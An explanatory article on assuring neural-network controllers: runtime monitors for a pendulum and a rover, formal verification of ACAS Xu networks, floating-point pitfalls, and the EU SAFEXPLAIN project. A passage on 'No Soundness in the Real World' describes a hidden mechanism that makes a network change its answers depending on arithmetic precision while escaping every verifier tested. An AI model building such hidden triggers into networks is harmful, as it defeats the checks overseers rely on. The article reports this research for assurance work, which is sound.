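A motor turns the pendulum's horizontal arm, and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller moves the arm to keep the pole upright. Four numbers describe the state: the angles of the arm and the pole, and the speed at which each is changing. The fallback controller multiplies each number's deviation from its target by a fixed factor and adds the results to get the motor command. The learned controller is a small network with 769 parameters. The team trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which tried 50 candidate networks at a time over 250 generations. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a pendulum doesn't need a neural network, but its fast motion makes it a good test of timing.

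The fallback can rescue the pole from some states but not from others. Control engineers call the recoverable states the region of attraction. No formula gives its exact shape for this pendulum, so the team approximated it with an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional relative of an ellipse, meant to lie entirely inside the true region. The monitor then computes an instability index:

index = x′Px

Here x is the list of four numbers written as a column, x′ is the same list written as a row, and P is a table of 16 weights that defines the ellipsoid. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface.

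As a simplified example with invented weights, suppose the index were (tilt / 10)² + (speed / 100)², with the pole's tilt in degrees and its speed in degrees per second. A pole that leans 6 degrees and isn't moving scores 0.36, so the network keeps control. If the same pole is falling at 80 degrees per second, the index is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the monitor switches to the fallback. The real index also includes products of the four numbers, so it can treat a pole that is falling outward differently from one that is swinging back.

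The fallback keeps control until the index drops below 0.1, rather than handing it back to the network as soon as the index drops below 1. In the simplified version, a pole leaning 3 degrees and standing still could have an index below 0.1. With a single threshold, control could switch back and forth many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out motors and other moving parts. The Pisa team chose 0.1 by trial.

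In the reported episode, someone pushes the pole hard, and the network's response makes the situation worse. The monitor switches to the fallback, which steadies the pole, and the network then resumes control.

### Why a late answer counts as a fault

A pole keeps falling while the network computes, so a command that was right for its position several milliseconds ago may now push it the wrong way. Machine-learning frameworks and the chips that speed them up are built for a good average response time, and individual answers can take much longer. The monitor therefore also checks whether a new answer has arrived. If it hasn't, the monitor records a missed deadline, and the fallback can take over even if the answer would have been correct.

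The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. The team measured how long the individual steps took over 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest (microseconds) | Longest (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Computing the instability index | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Selecting the controller | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Full round trip through the network | 289 | 3,976 |

The slowest round trip finished 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond limit, a margin of 0.6 percent of the period. Nesti and colleagues note that the maximum is below the limit, but the sample is too small to show that it will stay there. At one sample per control cycle, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of balancing. By the reasoning behind the three million hours of warehouse testing, zero late answers in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000. At 250 cycles a second, that would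 be one late answer about every 13 seconds.

If the network answers late, the fallback can step in, so the pole need not fall. The thin margin mainly threatens the network's usefulness, since frequent late answers would leave the fallback in charge much of the time. Safety depends more on the steps on the real-time side, which took only a few microseconds even in the slowest cases, though these are measured maxima, not proven limits. Even with a tiny network, the slowest round trip took nearly 14 times as long as the fastest, and the team expects the larger networks needed for vision to require hardware acceleration and a new timing analysis.

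### The missing look ahead

The pendulum's monitor checks the pole's current state but doesn't predict where the next command will take it. In principle, one bad command could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback cannot recover it, before the monitor runs again. Nesti and colleagues say that guaranteeing stability would require simulating one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was tight, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The last two are good reasons to expect few failures, but without the prediction the design has no proof of safety.

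The ellipsoid could also wrongly include states from which the fallback cannot recover. Even a few would cause the monitor to leave the network in control for too long. The team looked for such states by simulating starting points on the ellipsoid's surface while varying the pendulum model's parameters by 5 percent. They found none, but they point out that sampling cannot rule them out and that the real pendulum differs from any simulation. If such states were found, engineers could shrink the region by switching to the fallback at an index below 1.

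*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that centers on prediction and doesn't require engineers to prove that either controller is safe. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and a second controller extends it into a plan meant to end somewhere safe, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping. The monitor simulates the whole plan on a model of the machine. If the machine stays safe throughout and can remain safe afterward, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed.

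The machine always has a safe plan because it starts with one and the monitor only ever replaces it with another safe plan. This proves that the controllers cannot cause an accident, even if both produce nonsense. In simulated flights, neural networks flying F-16s without the monitor caused a collision. With the monitor, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The proof assumes that the monitor's check is correct, which requires an accurate model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds if the real system deviates significantly from that model. Checking whole plans also takes far more computing than calculating the pendulum's index, which takes less than half a microsecond. A late check doesn't endanger the machine, but if most checks are late, the machine will keep following old plans and get little done.

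A monitor that rejected every command from the network would be safe but useless. One measure of a monitor's usefulness is how late it intervenes while still preventing an accident. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the switching rule automatically from a proof that the fallback is safe. In simulations of small power grids with neural controllers, the monitor switched to the fallback, on average, only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the network kept control almost as long as it safely could.

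### The rover in the corridor

Nesti and colleagues' second machine is a Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled rover made by AgileX. It had to drive through about 20 metres of laboratory corridor with a right and a left turn, avoid the walls and a few small obstacles, and stop at a QR code at the end. It carries a webcam, used only to read the QR code, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software reduces the lidar's readings, up to 300,000 points per sweep, to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The network takes these distances and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning in simulated corridors, rewarding progress and penalising collisions.

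A hypervisor again separates the network from the monitor, but both sides of the rover run Linux. The safety side runs a stripped-down version without internet access. Only the safety side receives the lidar data directly and controls the motors. The lidar delivers ten sweeps a second, so the whole system works in cycles of 100 milliseconds.

The monitor uses three zones based on the measured distances, because no ellipsoid describes safe driving in a corridor. The fallback limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The team set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor, which makes braking hard to calculate.

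To test the forward zones, the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed, about 3 metres per second, and sent the rover towards a wall. At that speed, it covers 30 centimetres between two lidar sweeps. The zones slowed the rover in steps, and it stopped before the wall. In a normal run, the network reached the QR code without a safety stop. The network cannot command more than 1 metre per second, so the limits in the two outer zones had no effect.

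Then the team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In the last test, they simulated an attacker who doubled every command from the network, which let the rover travel at up to 2 metres per second. It began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The zones limited its speed in the curves and at times on the straight, and the rover reached the QR code without a safety stop.

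The researchers concede that doubling the commands may not be a proper cyberattack. The simulated attacker used an input they had built into the network's side for this purpose. The result shows that the zones can handle excessive commands, but not that the hypervisor would stop an intruder from breaking through it.

The attack also exposes a weakness in the side zones. The team kept these small because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They argue that small zones are enough because the network limits the rover to 1 metre per second, which is slow enough to avoid a collision. But that limit is part of the component that the architecture is supposed to treat as untrusted, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover got through, but at a speed that the argument for small side zones did not cover.

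Nesti and colleagues report no collisions in these tests, but they don't give the number of runs or a failure rate. The tests show that the architecture works on a real machine, but they provide no basis for assigning a performance level. The researchers also report that they had to divide the rover's ports between the two sides and that the robot software they used sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

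### What a proof adds

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a guard to the same type of rover for inspecting nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot. The untrusted part is a conventional route planner that works with probabilities, not a neural network. The guard's only rule is to stop the rover if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A small relay program normally passes the planner's speed commands to the wheels, but replaces them with zero when the guard signals a stop.

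Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program, to prove that whenever the guard has recorded that an obstacle is too close, it will eventually record that the rover has stopped. The proven property includes no deadline because the tool cannot express one. The guard records the stop right after sending the command, so the proof would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The team separately proved that the relay's logic gives priority to a stop request, using a model of the relay rather than the program that runs on the rover.

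In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the rover's way, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the guard intervened so often at first that they had to adjust the route planner. They say the proofs leave out perception errors, delayed messages and imprecise motors, among other things. The guard and the planner also share a computer and a lidar, although the intended design would separate them.

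Benjumea and colleagues note that stopping may be unsafe if the rover ends up near a hazard. A simple electrical cut-off could do everything their present guard does. They want to extend the guard to actions that a cut-off cannot perform, such as returning to a door, for which proofs would be more valuable. The evidence about braking and timing is stronger for the Pisa rover, and the evidence that the guard's logic contains no mistakes is stronger for Safe-ROS, but a product would need both.

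### When the monitor's own sensing is learned

Each of these monitors needs accurate information about the machine and its surroundings. For the pendulum, this comes from two angle sensors. The rover's monitor needs only distances, because anything solid in the corridor counts as an obstacle. Nesti and colleagues chose lidar over the camera because it measures these distances directly, without a learned model to interpret the data. They recommend a check for lidar faults but did not build one. The network and the monitor use the same three distances, so neither would detect an obstacle that the lidar misses.

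Outside a corridor, a guard often needs more information than distance. NVIDIA's trailer system has to determine whether a person is present, and a self-driving car has to predict where a cyclist will go. A guard for such tasks usually relies on learned perception itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not regard it as strongly assurable.

Nesti and colleagues illustrate the problem with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", so it never determined where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same tracking software would probably not have braked. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs address part of this problem, but the paper leaves these to future work.

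Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is their layered design, and they cite nuclear power stations as an example. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system turns it off if the other two fail. Engineers assure the shutdown system to the highest standard. The limitation system doesn't need such strong evidence because its main purpose is to make expensive emergency shutdowns rare.

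In a self-driving car, a learned driving system would take the place of the operational control. A separate learned system, preferably with its own sensors, would detect danger, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last resort. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car hard for an unidentified obstacle. The second learned system would also register only an obstacle, but it could change lanes well before the emergency brake was needed.

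Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but two learned detectors may well fail on the same scenes. The safety argument in Bloomfield and Rushby's design therefore relies on the conventional last layer. In a car, this is the emergency brake, which stops the car abruptly and has limited coverage.

To reduce these drawbacks, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple backup guards, each for a small set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a motorway, a guard using cameras and conventional image processing could see further ahead and reduce the speed earlier. A detector would select the right guard for the conditions, and it would need strong assurance of its own. They think the detector may be possible without machine learning, since recognising a motorway is easier than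 recognising everything on it, but they present the idea as a proposal, not a tested system.

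## A collision-avoidance network for drones: what a proof covers

Formal verification examines the neural network itself, which engineers can skip if they use a runtime monitor. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range, while testing can cover only some of those inputs. Much of the work on verification uses networks from research on ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and tells them which way to turn.

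### From a huge table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The developers calculated in advance how good each advisory would be in a vast number of situations and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the computer finds the entry closest to the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score.

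Seven values describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version thinned out by a factor of 180. It still holds five scores for each of 120 million situations, which takes 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per score. That is too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. The researchers estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit the old hardware.

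The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The best and second-best advisories often score almost the same, so a small error in the scores can change which one comes out best. When trained with an ordinary error measure, the network gave the same turning advisory as the table only 72 to 74 percent of the time. The researchers then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, which raised agreement to between 90 and 94 percent.

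The final network takes up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. In millions of simulated encounters, it did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smooth output, which doesn't jump from one grid point to the next as the table's does. The network is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with the table, which makes it harder to say what a correct network would do.

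One large network took too long to compute, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

The proofs concern research prototypes, not equipment that aircraft carry. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 networks as an early prototype, and until then the development of ACAS Xu had focused on the table.

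### A proof by hand

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A small network in the Reluplex paper has one input x, two such units and an output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval propagation sends the whole range through the network at once. The first unit's output, a, lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. Because the upper bound is above 1.5, this calculation doesn't prove that the network meets the requirement.

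The requirement is still true, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because interval propagation treats a and b as independent, although both depend on x. An output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting the problem into two cases tightens the bound on y to its exact value, 1. If x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and y equals a, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, a is zero and y equals b, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the requirement holds.

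Each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly. Their verifier, Reluplex, postpones splitting units into cases. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the unit only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

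Newer verifiers also calculate better bounds before they split anything. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

Here x cancels out because the formulas, unlike the intervals, show how a and b depend on x. This proves the requirement without splitting. Larger networks usually need both techniques.

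### What Reluplex proved and disproved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the ACAS Xu networks and searched for inputs that violate them. Such an input is a counterexample, and a completed search that finds none is a proof. These are seven of the ten:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
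| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never ranks worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 disproved | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, second set of conditions: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
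| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Disproved | 11 hours |

The remaining three requirements each concerned a single network, and Reluplex proved all of them, the slowest in 50 hours.

The two requirements that failed did so for different reasons. The counterexample to the eighth requirement revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The second requirement failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

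The researchers also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to the inputs don't change the advisory. Proofs take much longer as the range of inputs grows. For one situation, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove local robustness for changes of up to 0.01 in each input, and 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Even the successful proofs cover only part of the system. They describe the network's output when the situation is known exactly, but ACAS Xu has to work with imperfect sensors. According to Julian and colleagues, it considers several possible situations, weights them and combines the scores. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. With invented scores, where lower is better, the result could be:

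| | Turn left | Clear of conflict | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly left | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Intruder slightly right | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A turn has the best score in each situation, which satisfies the third requirement, but "clear of conflict" has the best average score. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers each situation separately. It also does not show that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow the advisories. Katz and colleagues leave that question to future work, which would have to combine their method with a model of how the aircraft move.

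### From days to seconds

Verifiers have become far faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The ACAS Xu part now has 186 questions, each pairing a requirement with a network, and a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered every question, proving the requirement in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

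Judging by the order of the published results, one of the three, PyRAT, proved the first requirement for all 45 networks in under three seconds each. The seventh requirement, on which Reluplex had timed out, is false, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Some of the speed comes from graphics processors, and some from better bounds and better ways of choosing which case to split.

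Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main part of the competition. They recorded 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, although this count includes missing counterexamples. Verifiers can have bugs, so a claimed proof may be wrong. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

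A network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. The winning tool proved all 18 requirements for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these requirements allow only a single pixel to change. The results for traffic-sign recognition were much worse. Those networks suit small chips because nearly all their parameters are either +1 or −1, and the best of them recognises 96 percent of German signs in ordinary tests. The competition posed 45 questions about whether slight changes to a picture could change a network's answer. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and the winner found counterexamples in 36.

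### The network on the chip

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a chip rounds after almost every step. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The result is 1 in the 64-bit format, or in the 32-bit format if the chip subtracts before it adds. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the chip handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change between runs.

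The competition organisers check each counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the network, because an input very close to the boundary may count as a violation on one system and not on another. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors in the verifier could in principle invalidate a proof.

Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that such errors can be exploited. They took images that a verifier had certified as robust and found slightly altered versions, within the certified range, that the network misclassified. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity demonstrate a more drastic failure in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They added a few units that compute sums like the one above to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The result reveals which kind of arithmetic the network is running on, and a hidden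 mechanism then changes the network's answers.

One version, which reacts to precision, recognised 98 percent of the digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, which reacts to the order of additions, scored 0.1 percent on a graphics processor when given images one at a time and 98 percent when given ten at once. The mechanism that reacts to precision went undetected by every verifier the researchers tested, including β-CROWN, which the 2026 competition winner builds on.

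These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment does not show that rounding often changes the answers of ordinary ones. It matters most for security, for instance when a maker buys a trained model from a supplier and relies on a proof to show that it is harmless. For an honest network, a margin can protect the proof. Suppose a verifier proves that the best advisory beats every other by at least m, and engineers show that no score on the chip differs from its ideal value by more than e. The chip then picks the same advisory as long as:

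m > 2e

The factor of two is there because the best score can get worse by e while a rival improves by e. Scholz and colleagues' error budget for the motor controller is one way to work towards a value for e. But a proof needs a limit on the error that holds for every input in the range, so measuring the error on test inputs is not enough.

Certification experts have often treated the implementation of models in software and hardware as a separate problem. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales and other companies and institutes, acknowledges concerns about floating-point effects and response times but largely leaves implementation out of its analysis.

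Quantization changes a network more than ordinary floating-point rounding does. If two advisories score 0.524 and 0.516, storing the scores to two decimal places makes them equal. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found in 2020 that quantizing a robust network can make it non-robust, and the reverse. A network may also be robust with a certain number of bits but not with more. A proof for the original network therefore doesn't carry over to the compressed one, and engineers have to verify the version they install. *MUC-G4* (2025) proposes a way to verify the compressed network incrementally instead of starting again, and includes the ACAS Xu networks among its test cases.

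Quantization also helps with verification, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided the total fits the available space. Szász and colleagues see promise in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled whole numbers, because its rounding error has a known limit. They also note that a proof can cover floating-point arithmetic if the verifier follows the device's exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations. This is more realistic for a microcontroller that always runs the same instructions than for a graphics processor in a data centre.

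Differences between devices also arise before the network receives its input. In 2021, Cidon and colleagues ran one image-recognition model on several phones, using nearly identical pictures. For 14 to 17 percent of the images, at least one phone classified the image differently from the others. They traced much of the disagreement to the phones' image processing and to compression formats. A proof about the network would not cover either, even if it accounted for every rounding step on the chip.

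### Requirements that fit in a formula

Formal verification works best for small controllers whose inputs are physical quantities. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of angles and "near" is a range of distances, so an engineer can write the requirement as a few inequalities. Another part of the 2026 competition concerned a controller for a simulated four-rotor drone. The aim was to prove that a quantity similar to the pendulum's instability index keeps falling, which would show that the drone settles down. Two tools answered all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A proof covers every point in the region it examines, whereas the pendulum team could only sample points on the edge of the pendulum's safe region. However, a second neural network approximates the drone's physics in these questions, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is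 accurate.

A camera image has no such convenient description. Even a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 numbers, and nobody has found inequalities that are true when a person is in the picture and false otherwise. People vary too much in pose, clothing and distance for the pixel values to share any simple property. Anyone who found such inequalities could use them as the detector and would not need to train a network. Delseny and colleagues list specifying what a model should do as one of seven main challenges, separate from verifying the model.

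Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They start from a picture that a person has labelled and show that small changes to the pixels do not alter the network's answer. In one set of questions in the competition, about indoor robots, the changes come from moving the camera by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 requirements, but a camera on a moving robot shifts much further between two frames.

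Training a network to withstand larger changes reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to tolerate changes of up to about 3 percent of the brightness range in every pixel. It classifies 57 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the classification both correct and robust for only 35 percent. The Fraunhofer detector also made a different kind of error when it missed a person bending down to tie a shoe, because no slight change in brightness turns a picture of someone standing into a picture of someone bending down.

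A more ambitious approach adds a second network that generates pictures from a few meaningful numbers. In one example from the competition, these are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values for the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network. The requirement that the estimated distance be close to the distance given to the generator can then again be written as a formula. Of 21 such requirements, the best tools proved 8 and disproved 12. But a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator's training data contained nobody crouching behind a box, a proof about a person detector would probably not cover that case.

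## A European attempt to make deep learning certifiable

Nobody can write a formula that picks out people in a camera image, so proofs like those for ACAS Xu usually can't be produced for camera-based detectors. The SAFEXPLAIN project looked for other kinds of evidence that a certifier might accept. The European Union funded the project from October 2022 to September 2025 to make deep learning (neural networks with many layers) fit for safety functions in trains, cars and spacecraft. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) led the project, working with the research centres IKERLAN and RISE, the space company AIKO, the automotive company NavInfo Europe and the functional-safety firm exida Development.

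*SAFEXPLAIN* (Abella, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways the partners planned to reconcile such models with functional safety. They would add checks on individual predictions, design a safe system around the model, write software libraries that follow the safety rules, and configure the chip to make its timing more predictable.

### How much depends on the model

The more a system relies on a model, the stronger the evidence the model needs. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a report on the project's first 18 months in CORDIS, the EU's research database, distinguishes three degrees of reliance. The model may supply only additional safety information, intervene in managing safety, or perform the safety function itself.

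An obstacle detector on a train could have any of these roles. If it only highlights objects on the driver's screen and misses a tree, the driver is no worse off than without it, unless the driver relies on the screen. If it can request braking alongside a conventional system, the two share the task. On a train with no driver, it may be the only component that can detect the tree, and then its own failure rate has to meet the target.

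SAFEXPLAIN also produced *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex to conventional functional safety management. It starts from the usual V-model, in which each step of specification and design has a matching test, and adds the steps that AI requires. These include rules for preparing training data, training the model and running it on the device.

### From camera image to decision

In the project's core demonstration, the model influences the decision but does not make it alone, according to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). In the space version, a spacecraft approaches a satellite to dock with it. A neural network finds the satellite in greyscale camera images and estimates its position and orientation.

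A supervision component then assesses whether the estimate can be trusted, and diagnostics check for faulty sensors, late images and gradual drift. A decision function produces the result, while a safety-control component monitors whether docking is still feasible. Everything runs on an NVIDIA Orin, a powerful computer for robots and vehicles.

Suppose the network estimates that the satellite is 12 metres away in one image and 19 metres away in the next, taken a tenth of a second later. A docking spacecraft cannot move that fast, so a simple rule can reject the second value without any information about how the network produced it. A second copy of the same network would not help, because it would also output 19. BSC's *Safexplain* software therefore runs models "redundantly and with diversity", which makes it less likely that one hardware fault or one wrong prediction causes a failure.

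The car version has a similar structure. In SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), one component detects lanes and objects, another applies written rules to decide when to brake or warn of a collision, and a third monitors perception quality. An engineer can read the braking rules line by line, but they work for a pedestrian only if the first component has detected that person.

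### Demonstrations without certificates

At an event that BSC hosted in 2025, AIKO simulated a docking approach and disturbed it with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected all of these anomalies. The company's own engineers chose the faults, and *SAFEXPLAIN* doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of false alarms.

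The other two demonstrators also relied on simulation. The car drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. For the train, SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) explains that IKERLAN simulated the algorithms' inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) calls the examples in its published software "toy" examples. AIKO nevertheless concludes that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", a claim that goes well beyond a simulated approach.

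No authority appears to have certified any of the three demonstrator systems, as neither CORDIS nor AIKO reports a certificate. CORDIS reports that unnamed "relevant entities in the domain" assessed the safety lifecycle positively, but the lifecycle is a way of working rather than a product. The project plan in CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems* also called for reviews by exida's certification experts and by independent outsiders.

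Certification elsewhere has also begun with processes. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification that the Fraunhofer team borrowed for its person detector. The certificate covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. For railways, by contrast, the German project safe.trAIn reports that no concrete standards exist yet for AI-based perception in driverless trains.

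### Finding faults before release

An explanation method can help engineers find out what a model has learned. One of the simplest covers part of an image with a grey patch and records how far the model's score falls. Suppose a detector gives a worker a score of 0.94 for "person". The score falls to 0.91 with the head covered, 0.90 with the legs covered, and 0.22 with the orange safety vest covered. Repeating this across the whole image and colouring each area by the size of the drop produces a heat map that shows the vest in red.

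The engineers now have reason to suspect that the model detects vests more than people. If everyone in the training and test images wore a vest, the model could have excellent test accuracy and still miss people without one. To check, the engineers photograph people without vests and count the misses. They use that count as the evidence for the assurance case, and the heat map to decide which pictures to take.

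IKERLAN also hopes that explanations will help persuade certification authorities that a sensor's model is properly trained. This use is more demanding because a certifier who accepts a misleading heat map may approve a faulty detector, whereas engineers can drop a mistaken suspicion after a few more tests.

### Judging an output in operation

Once the machine is running, no engineer is there to study heat maps, so a component has to determine automatically whether to use an output. CORDIS lists three reasons not to trust one. The input may differ from the training data, for example when a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people. The model may be unreliable even on inputs that look familiar. The image may also contain too little information, for instance when one object hides another.

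To detect unfamiliar inputs, engineers often compare the network's internal features for a new image with those for the training images. Suppose 99 percent of ordinary images lie within a distance of 4 from their nearest training image. If the engineers set the limit at 4, the system rejects the dog, which is at a distance of 7, but it also rejects 1 percent of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average. The system could brake only after several rejections in a row, but the machine would keep moving until then.

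A network can also give a wrong answer on a familiar image, so engineers add uncertainty estimates. One method is to train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs differ. Five networks might all estimate the distance to the satellite at between 11.9 and 12.1 metres, but if their estimates range from 9 to 20 metres, the system should not use the average.

The engineers then have to choose a rejection threshold. In an invented test of 1,000 images, the average estimate is seriously wrong for 50:

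| Reject if the spread exceeds | Images rejected | Correct estimates lost | Wrong estimates accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 1 metre | 120 | 80 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 metres | 300 | 254 | 4 | 0.6% |

Tightening the limit from 1 metre to 0.5 catches six more errors but also rejects another 174 correct estimates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. A slow vehicle can stop, while a spacecraft has to hold its position or back away. In the four errors the tighter limit still misses, all five networks give roughly the same wrong answer, and an even tighter limit might reject most of the good estimates before it caught them.

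The table's results hold only for images like the 1,000 in the test. Under distribution shift, uncertainty estimates can get worse along with the predictions, so the networks may agree confidently on an image unlike any they were trained on. This is one reason to use both checks. Researchers are also trying uncertainty estimates in aviation, where *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses them to check a system that calculates an aircraft's position from images of the runway.

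SAFEXPLAIN describes such checks as explaining whether a prediction can be trusted. They work more like runtime monitors than explanation methods, because a spread of 11 metres is a reason to reject an estimate but does not show what in the image misled the networks.

### Reconstructing an accident

Investigators want to know why a particular output was wrong. They can compute a heat map afterwards, but only if the device stored the image and they can run the exact compressed model from the device on the same hardware.

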